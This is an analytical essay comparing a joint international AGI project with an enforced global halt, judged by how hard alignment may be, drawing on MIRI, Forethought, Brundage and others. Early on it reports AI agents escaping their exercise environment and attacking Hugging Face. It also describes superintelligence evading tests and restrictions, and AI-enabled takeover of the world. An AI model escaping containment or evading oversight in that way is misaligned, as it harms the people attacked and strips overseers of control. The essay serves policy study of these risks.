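# A Single International AGI Project or a Global Halt: Which Does Hard Alignment Favour?

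## The two proposals and what they share

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and many of their own researchers expect superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to follow. Some people who study the matter think that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely, but they disagree about what governments should do. One camp wants a group of governments to develop AGI together in a single project and forbid everyone else to develop it. The other wants governments to forbid everyone, themselves included, to develop AGI until researchers have solved the safety problem.

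The two camps start from much the same diagnosis. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) hold that AI systems will probably soon far outperform human experts in every cognitive field, and that the default course is highly likely to end in catastrophe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff argue for a halt, but a supporter of a joint project could accept both claims. Barnett and Scher trace the danger to four sources: developers losing control of powerful systems, malicious people misusing them, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime uses AI to make its rule permanent. The camps disagree mostly about loss of control. The other dangers are relevant because any ban needs great powers to enforce it, and because a single project would hold a great deal of power.

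### Alignment, compute and racing

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend; a system that does not is misaligned. Alignment is difficult because developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numerical settings until the outputs score well on some measure, but a system can score well for reasons that no longer hold in situations the training never covered. With weaker systems, people can usually catch the failure and train again. A superintelligence would be better than its overseers at working out when it is being tested and at finding ways round its restrictions, so they might not get a second chance to correct a misaligned one.

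Failures of control already happen on a smaller scale. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, dates the recent growth in concern to July of that year, after AI agents that OpenAI was running in an exercise broke out of their environment and spent days attacking the technology firm Hugging Face. Humans learned of this only when Hugging Face raised the alarm. People did eventually stop the agents, but worried researchers do not expect people to be able to stop a superintelligence.

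Compute is the hardware and the operations that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. Compute matters to policy because developers have advanced the frontier (the most capable systems of the day) in large part by using more of it. It is also the most physical ingredient of AI, since a frontier training run needs large numbers of specialised chips that few firms can make, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Governments that want to restrict frontier AI therefore tend to target the chips first.

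Developers or states race when they speed up and accept risks they would otherwise refuse, because each expects a rival to get there first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, he said that even developers who are frightened of the technology fear slowing down, because another company or country could pull ahead. Miles Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that several companies have systems of fairly similar capability, so none has a large enough lead to give some of it up for safety.

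An intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress that arises when AI systems do AI research, would make the trap worse. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that no rival could close. A single cautious company can do little about this, because its competitors carry on without it. Both camps conclude that governments have to agree to end the race.

### One ban, with or without an exception

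Supporters of a joint project propose that several governments sponsor and oversee a single AGI project and forbid all other frontier development. A global halt is an enforced international ban on advancing frontier AI. It exempts no developer and lasts until the world meets agreed safety conditions.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes that Forethought describes as work in progress, observes that proposals for an international project to manage AI risk generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project, and under limits even there. People tend to overlook this ban on outside development, but much of a joint project's effect depends on it. If private companies could go on training frontier systems, the project would be just one more competitor.

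Under a plan from the Future of Life Institute (2024), an international facility would host all frontier training runs, and a monitoring agency would check what everyone else was doing. Restrictions on chip imports would give the agency enforcement power, because only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe compute practices could accumulate large amounts of compute. The facility would share its finished models with others under the agency's supervision. Without the facility, the plan would still have a monitoring agency with control over chips, which is close to what a global halt would need.

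The two treaties could share most of their text. Both would stop OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek from training a more capable system, and both would stop the American and Chinese governments from doing so alone. Both need a definition of frontier AI, a way to find large stocks of chips, and a penalty that even a powerful state would want to avoid. Both also have to deal with holdouts (states outside the agreement that can still develop frontier AI) and covert projects (secret efforts that breach the agreement, usually run by a state that has signed it).

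Because of this overlap, some common arguments don't favour either proposal. If nobody could enforce a ban on frontier AI, that would be a serious objection to a halt, but the joint project would also fail, or at least go back to being one competitor among several. Complaints about lost profits or about inspectors in private data centres also apply to both. An argument can favour one proposal over the other only if it concerns the exception for the joint project. For instance, states might sign a ban more readily if they had a share in the one permitted project, or a permitted project might make secret work easier to disguise.

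The exception is a legal, supervised place where development may continue while it is banned everywhere else. Supporters of a joint project disagree about what may be built there. Brundage's preferred version has a coalition of companies and countries first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work on safety and agree on a plan, and then scale AI well beyond human intelligence. He does not claim to be certain that this is the right plan overall. Forethought suggests limiting the project by type of ability instead, so that it holds back only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promotes useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. A system good enough at general reasoning to forecast wars may also be good at designing its successor, and Forethought concedes in the note that it is uncertain whether developers can separate abilities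 so neatly.

The most cautious version of a joint project would be nearly the same as a halt. It would be allowed to study existing systems and test alignment methods on them, but not to build anything more capable. A supporter of a halt could accept such a project without giving up anything, since a halt forbids advancing the frontier but allows safety research. The proposals first conflict over scaling decisions, meaning decisions to train or deploy a system more capable than any before. Somebody in a joint project has the authority to approve such a step, whereas under a halt nobody does until the agreed conditions are met.

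Those conditions also mean that a halt need not end AI development. Once researchers had met them, someone would presumably build AGI, and a joint project might well be the builder. A person can therefore favour a halt first and a collaboration afterwards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came close to this position at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company were willing to join. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records his answer, "I think so", and his remark that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near. The two proposals conflict over what to do before anyone has solved alignment.

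A global halt also differs from the shorter pauses that some groups propose. Forethought sketches a convention under which, once AI crossed certain thresholds, the United States would stop frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* gives its length as a couple of years. A fixed-length pause ends on schedule whatever researchers have learned, while a global halt lasts until the safety conditions hold, which could take three years or sixty. Much of the case for and against a halt follows from this open-ended length.

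### Three things called "CERN for AI"

Supporters of a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first proposed the idea publicly at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. People have since applied the name to almost any publicly backed AI venture, which has caused much confusion. The Simon Institute, an international governance organisation in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some are meant to provide a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, some to test models, some to keep Europe competitive in compute, and some to build frontier models jointly. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for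 AI* (2025) likewise found overlapping and competing descriptions, and sorted them into five concepts. Three meanings are enough for comparing a joint project with a halt.

The first proposal is a joint frontier developer that absorbs the others. The Future of Life Institute's central facility is a clear example. Brundage's version pools the resources of many countries and companies into one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites. He acknowledges that the name leaves a lot open, including whether the project replaces existing developers or works alongside them. If it only works alongside them, there is no ban, and the project falls outside the dispute.

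People also use the label for a new publicly funded laboratory, usually European. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes one with trustworthy AI as its core mission and a budget of €35 billion over three years, much of it for compute. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced money for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. A Commission spokeswoman later called the reference symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers", which would give its members more sovereignty and more weight in world AI governance. These plans would add a developer to the field and leave OpenAI and its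 rivals free to continue developing AI.

The remaining sense of "CERN for AI" is a safety research centre, which is the kind Marcus himself favours. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, says it would need its own data centres, lasting public money, and privileged access to the companies' best models and the data behind them. It could produce tests and auditing tools that profit-seeking firms have little reason to pay for. But Chatham House points out that such a centre would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on commercial laboratories to share what they know. Only the joint frontier developer is a rival to a global halt. A safety centre is compatible with a halt, a joint project, or the present race.

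### How hard alignment might be

Which proposal looks wiser depends heavily on how hard alignment turns out to be. A rough four-level scale of difficulty is enough to distinguish the positions.

1. Easy: present methods mostly suffice. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate well, test it before release and correct the faults they find, and this approach, with steady improvement, keeps working all the way up.
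2. Moderate: alignment takes years of serious work. The methods for superintelligence do not exist yet, but researchers can see roughly what to try and can tell whether they are getting closer.
3. Hard: alignment takes decades of work or new science, and present methods would probably fail. They might fail late, after appearing to work on weaker systems.
4. Unsolvable in practice: a method may exist in principle, but nobody will find one that people could justifiably trust, on any timescale for which governments can plan.

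The levels measure how hard it is to align superintelligence. Somebody can think that a system of roughly human ability would be easy to align and still rate superintelligence as hard, because people could no longer check its work. The levels also measure the amount of work needed, which is only loosely tied to calendar time. If AI systems could do trustworthy alignment research, decades of work might take fewer years, though people would first have to know that those systems were trustworthy.

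Brundage notes that people disagree about how hard the safety problem will be and how much AI will help to solve it, but that everyone accepts it is not fully solved. In a September 2026 post quoted by Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote that there is not yet a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This does not settle how hard the problem is, because a plan could be lacking today whether the problem needs five years or fifty.

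The dispute is sharpest among people who already believe alignment is hard. To them, a joint project offers able researchers, a great deal of compute and relief from competition, but it would also be the only place where anyone could lawfully build the AGI they fear. They disagree about whether allowing that one exception would help humanity survive or kill everyone.

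## The case for a single international project

Supporters of a joint project think the exception would help humanity survive, because a developer without rivals would lose little by waiting and so could be careful. It could stop whenever its systems reached a dangerous point. Its researchers could then study and repair the systems that worried them, and start again once they were satisfied.

### How a monopoly would buy time

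Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how competition could make AGI development less safe. A leading developer may need to pause once its systems reach some critical level, so that its alignment team can add safeguards and test them. If competitors are close behind, pausing lets a less careful developer take the lead. Bostrom doesn't commit to this view, and notes that if AGI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, competition would be good for the usual reasons. But people who expect alignment to be hard can't easily see AGI that way, and they place great value on a developer's freedom to pause.

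A project can be free of rivals because it is far ahead of them or because the law forbids them to compete. A lead shrinks whenever the project pauses. A project that is twelve months ahead and pauses for four months at each of two dangerous points has four months of lead left, assuming its rivals learned nothing from it in the meantime. A ban, while it holds, lets the project pause for as long as it needs. Brundage sees a further benefit in a very large lead, because a small project could not catch up even if it ignored safety altogether.

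The dangerous points would probably come during an intelligence explosion, when a few months could bring as much progress as several years do now, leaving a safety team little time to examine each new system. The philosopher Will MacAskill therefore wants a joint project to have at least a short-term monopoly, so that it can pause. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he argues that pauses of only months "could be hugely valuable". A monopoly would also let the project speed up less dangerous uses of AI, ban a few uses outright, and guard its models more easily.

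Supporters also expect better safety research from a joint project. Brundage points out that the best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable systems. Researchers who study how models work internally must either work inside a company or use public models that are somewhat behind the frontier. A joint project could let outside scientists examine the most capable systems, on site or through special interfaces, and could have each company's experts try to break the others' models. It could also put a large share of its compute into AI systems that do safety research under human supervision.

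This gives supporters an argument against a halt as well as against the race. If some faults appear only in systems more capable than today's, researchers under a halt would never see them, whereas a joint project could build a slightly more capable system, stop, and study it. The two camps disagree about whether people could safely take even that small step.

However, the pauses that supporters describe are short. MacAskill describes pauses of months, and Brundage says that a project that had not solved safety in time could "slow down for a bit". He adds that the number and competence of outsiders probably limit how long the delay could last. If alignment is hard, the project might have to wait for decades. It could wait that long only if nobody else could catch up, and its members would meanwhile be enforcing something very close to a global halt.

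### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which a single facility would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, would block any above this limit, and governments would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. The MAGIC facility would have no connection to the internet and would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

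MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that they could understand and prove safe. They would then slowly make the models more capable, but if they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". They concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central body, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They also warn that MAGIC's own safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For instance, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model would also make the largest models much more capable.

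MAGIC comes close to a global halt with one laboratory still doing research. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argues that capping everyone else's compute would let MAGIC do its research without being in a race, and that it should build powerful systems only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that this was safe. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now. This is compatible with the earlier proposal, since MAGIC would also have prohibited superintelligence until its researchers could show that it was safe.

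Brundage's civilian collaboration starts from the existing companies. A few companies and countries would join first, ideally with the United States in the lead, and others would follow. Members would keep improving their systems while they worked on security and safety, with no freeze at the start. Later they would pool chips, engineers and trade secrets to build far more capable systems, and he expects progress to speed up at that point. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step if members take it carelessly, but he thinks even a fairly reckless version may be safer than letting today's race continue. The project would then share the results, for instance by giving people everywhere remote access to its best models and by distributing weaker versions. He leaves open whether it would be illegal for outsiders to build a rival frontier system, since that would depend on how far the project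 had got.

MacAskill models his design on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, and calls his proposal "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, and he leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. Countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

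Under this plan, the project would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it would not need its own laboratory. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would also hold an encrypted part of every model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), and nobody could run a model unless two-thirds of the founding countries agreed. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI.

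Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the ban in Forethought's draft treaty is looser than MAGIC's. It begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, and the project could license larger runs if inspectors verified that the resulting system could not do much AI research. States that never signed would face exclusion from AI-related trade rather than a legal prohibition. MacAskill therefore also wants the project to have a decisive lead, so that it can slow down at crucial moments. It would gain this lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

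The designs therefore allow different amounts of time for solving alignment. MAGIC puts no deadline on its researchers as long as the treaty holds. MacAskill's project would hurry towards AGI so that it could go slowly near the end, which makes sense if a few months of work on nearly finished systems can solve the problem. If the problem needs decades, the project would have given up years of safety research to gain a few months. Brundage's plan could be fast or slow, because members would decide how carefully to proceed only after joining.

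### What MacAskill compares it with

MacAskill compares his proposed project with a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies, and a global project led by the United Nations. An American project would be less bureaucratic and might keep its secrets better, but it would put fewer limits on one country's power, and its lead might be smaller. Private companies would concentrate power less and probably innovate more, but they would be less likely to achieve a monopoly and might protect their models less well. A UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but MacAskill considers it less feasible and thinks it would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

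He tentatively concludes that an international project is the most desirable of the feasible proposals for governing the arrival of superintelligence. A halt is not among his main alternatives, so somebody who wants one could agree with all three comparisons and still reject the project. He may have left a halt out because political feasibility is first on his list of requirements.

### Bureaucracy and political power

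MacAskill's main doubts are that such a regime would be very unusual, might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and could concentrate power. A slow bureaucracy could fall behind its competitors, and an incompetent one could lose control of its own AI. Brundage answers "It could be!" when asked whether the project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He thinks some reluctance to take risks is part of the point, but he wants supporters to plan beforehand how to close the project down if it fails.

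Bostrom is more sceptical. He points out that no international body runs a frontier AI project, and no national government is publicly known to run one. A project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, would struggle to keep spies out. Theft would weaken the argument about time more than slowness would. A slow project would mostly delay the benefits of AI, as long as the ban on everyone else held. But if a rival stole the project's best model, the lead would disappear and the race would resume at a higher level of capability.

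The worry about power applies even if the project is well run. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. The project's board would choose the principles that its AI must follow. If an intelligence explosion turned that AI into a superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building a competitor. It could hand power back, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. A government project has no such authority above it, although foreign powers could still threaten it with war or cut off its chips. A project that included those powers and the whole chip supply chain would face even fewer outside threats.

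A joint project therefore has to rely on its members to restrain one another. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is 20% if one leader is in charge, but falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders would all have to take part.

The calculation treats the four leaders as independent, but they may not be. In a reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, a commenter called Ebenezer Dukakis says that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one political movement might win power in several member countries at once. If each further leader had a 60% chance of going along once the earlier ones had, the danger would be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%. That is 27 times as high as if the leaders were independent, though still well below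 20%. The calculation also assumes that no member can seize control alone. In MacAskill's design, the United States could decide most ordinary questions by itself and would have half the data centres on its soil, so preventing it from seizing control would depend heavily on whether the split weights and kill switches worked.

Brundage hopes to keep the AI in one place while spreading power over it widely. Governments often treat electricity companies similarly, allowing them to be monopolies but requiring them to serve everybody. Brundage suggests letting the public help set the rules for how the AI behaves, requiring more people to approve the most serious decisions, and choosing some decision-makers at random, so that no company or country can use its vote to slow the others down while it catches up in secret. He admits that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power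 much worse.

This danger matters less for people who expect alignment to be hard, because MacAskill and Hadshar assume that the project aligns its AI. If it failed, the superintelligence would not follow the board's principles, whoever sat on the board. Fear of a takeover could still make alignment failure more likely, because a country that expects to live under somebody else's world government has a strong reason to build its own AGI quickly.

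### Whether governments would agree to it

Some people who take the danger seriously think a joint project is a distraction. The versions governments might fund, such as a new European laboratory, would do little for safety because they would not restrain the leading companies. The version that would help requires all those companies to stop and merge, which looks politically hopeless. On this view, campaigners should ask directly for limits on dangerous AI and for inspectors to enforce them.

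The heads of the leading laboratories have mostly asked for common rules while continuing to compete. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis wanted a slightly slower pace and worldwide minimum safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026). By July he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. In September their companies were working on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

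Altman has at least discussed merging the main laboratories. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information, describes an internal OpenAI briefing on how the AI race might end. Under the "Demis plan", named after Hassabis, the laboratories would merge or pass their research through one international consortium, which would supply frontier models to the participating countries. The other possibilities were an international inspectorate and a single company shutting out all its rivals. Altman called the single-company outcome terrible. The News adds that he sees global regulatory oversight as the most balanced approach, but its wording leaves some doubt about which plan he prefers.

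A later OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, is clearer. It asks for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for a competitive market in which many companies can succeed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it on 30 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They were arguing against one company winning the race, not against a project run by governments, but such a project would also end the competition they want to preserve.

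World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination of AI development in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions. Countries can pace and coordinate AI development without building anything together, and not all researchers who want to delay superintelligence want a single developer. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, in *AI 2040*, for example, would delay superintelligence until 2040 while letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

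Supporters have two main replies to the objection that a joint project is infeasible. Brundage thinks countries and companies could build it up gradually. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. This would reduce the risk of joining, and even a small project could do useful work on security. But the project would have no monopoly until nearly everybody had joined, so for most of its existence it could not provide the extra time that is the main reason for having it.

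MacAskill has the better reply. He accepts that many of his proposals are far from anything governments would consider today, but says some event could suddenly change political opinion, and leaders might then set up a project quickly. Countries that believed superintelligence was near would fear losing all their power to whoever built it first, so they might accept terms they would now refuse. Somebody should therefore have a detailed design ready. This is a good reason to draft treaties, but it doesn't show that political opinion will shift in this way, and MacAskill himself thinks American leaders will probably not see an intelligence explosion coming.

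The reply also helps the case for a halt. Bostrom observes that if countries ever became willing to give up their own AGI projects for a joint one, they might also be willing to give them up in favour of an American company in which they could buy shares. They might likewise accept a halt, since a shock large enough to make the United States and China close their own frontier projects might leave them unwilling to let anyone continue.

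MacAskill's version of a joint project would give the United States a majority of the votes, partners to share the cost, and first claim on the most advanced chips. An American president might accept that sooner than a treaty under which nobody builds AGI. But the same terms would make the project less attractive to China, which would have to stop its own work and buy a minority share in a project that the United States largely controlled. If China refused, the project could safely pause for no longer than its lead over China allowed.

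## The case for a global halt

Even if China joined and the project had unlimited time, supporters of a halt would object, because they think nobody in the project would know how to build a superintelligence safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this argument in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a joint project would need a ban on everyone else, but they think even a single research institute could do harm under such a ban. They compare it to a team of alchemists from many countries, who can't turn lead into gold any more than a lone alchemist can. They also doubt that officials could keep refusing risky proposals for decades.

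### Testing the comparison with alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers lack the knowledge they need, and that governments wouldn't supply it by merging the AI laboratories. Similarly, a medieval king who put every alchemist in Europe into one well-funded workshop would have got no gold, because none of them knew about atomic nuclei. The alchemists wasted only money, whereas a project that wrongly believed it had solved alignment could kill everyone.

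The strength of the comparison depends on whether any amount of supervised work on advanced systems would produce the missing knowledge. If not, a joint project would be a slower and more expensive route to the same disaster. The comparison is much weaker if such work would succeed, since a project could do it first and build nothing dangerous until it had the answer.

The history of alchemy gives some support to both sides. Chemistry grew out of it, and in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, Guzey argued in 2023 that alignment was going through the same change and that such transitions "are the norm". But chemists couldn't make gold either, because that required nuclear physics. In 2025, physicists at CERN reported that collisions in their accelerator were turning lead into gold, in amounts far too small to see. An international collaboration was therefore able to make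 gold, but only after several centuries in which the crucial discoveries came from people who were not trying to make it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, thinks work on real systems has a good enough chance of success to justify a serious effort. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of the research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats this as an especially important use of AI, but also examines how it could fail.

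Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, are more doubtful. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable AGIs would have a better chance, but building them would carry a greater risk of misalignment. People would also need good reason to believe either that the AIs doing the research were trying to help or that useful work could be got from AIs that weren't. Scher and colleagues accept that relying on AGIs to solve alignment might work if developers were much more cautious than today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

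Nobody has evidence that settles this, so the alchemist comparison mostly restates the pessimistic view of alignment. It fits the view that alignment needs new science that experiments on AI won't provide. Someone who expects decades of ordinary, cumulative work can also call alignment hard, but has much less reason to accept the comparison.

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually. They would first invest in making adults more intelligent, hoping the enhanced people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them, apply them, and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Those people might also have to experiment on real AI systems, which would bring back the danger the halt had postponed.

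### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would let anyone carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

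The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would have prohibited both the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Hausenloy and colleagues chose the same limit for MAGIC, but applied it only to outsiders.

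Governments would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In practice developers manage closer to half that speed, at which 10²⁴ FLOP would take four years. Anyone training a frontier model in secret would therefore have to hide a much larger cluster or link many small ones.

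An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could act only unanimously. Under the council, a technical body would monitor chips and training runs. Its head could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A country could withdraw after giving a year's notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The treaty would also provide for sanctions and, as a last resort, force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

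Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because neither could achieve much alone. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. MIRI's terms would give China an equal vote from the first day, which MacAskill's project would not. This makes them more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States, which would give up its lead.

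The drafters admit that no government is ready to sign. They suggest that the two countries begin with smaller steps, such as sharing some information about their AI hardware and warning each other before large training runs.

### Why the agreement limits research

If governments limited only compute, researchers could still find better training methods and produce more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, so developers could then train it legally under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

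Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits obsolete before anyone had time to lower them. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, and monitoring chips would then be little help.

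The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. They agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

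It could also hinder alignment research, much of which looks for better ways to train models and often makes them more useful too. Developers introduced training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it later helped make chatbots a commercial success. Regulators would have to decide which such experiments to allow, and if they were too strict, they could slow the work that the halt is meant to make time for.

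### Is a 10% risk too high?

A government could sign MIRI's treaty without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and many people far less pessimistic than MIRI put the chance at about that level. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

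Societies don't tolerate risks anywhere near this high in other fields. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

This is a good argument against the present race, but supporters of a joint project can accept it. They also think a 10% risk is too high, and they hope that time and cooperation could reduce it to 1% or less. Someone who rejects the project on these grounds must also argue that it would not reduce the risk enough, which brings the dispute back to whether supervised work could solve alignment.

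A halt would also delay any cures for disease and protection against other catastrophes that safe superintelligence could provide, and people would go on dying in the meantime. Carlsmith weighs these losses against the benefits of delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation or permanently ruins its future. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misalignment by at least about 0.1 percentage points when humanity's long-term future matters most, or about 1 percentage point when only people alive today count.

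A long halt might pass this test even if alignment is hard. Suppose fifty years of research reduced the risk from 50% to 5%, or by 0.9 percentage points a year. That is nine times the 0.1 points needed to protect humanity's future. But most people alive today would die before the halt ended. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Bostrom counts only their interests and assumes they have 40 years left on average, which makes their yearly risk of death about 2.5%. He concludes that a slowdown should generally last a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks it would be a glaring moral omission to ignore future people, and would accept a longer delay. However, he criticises supporters of a halt who say it is justified even when the risk is 1% or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling.

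Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspectors might leak sensitive information.

### Surveillance and authoritarian power

Governments could use a halt to gain too much power over their citizens. Carlsmith finds even the methods for monitoring chips somewhat scary. He thinks governments would need far more surveillance to be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden research, and he calls the apparatus for that "extremely scary". He also worries that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries during a halt.

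Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware and track researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might become too powerful to remove. A halt would prevent this and give societies time to decide who should control such a system. Scher and colleagues add that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance. They suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes, sharing control among several countries, and being open about how officials use them.

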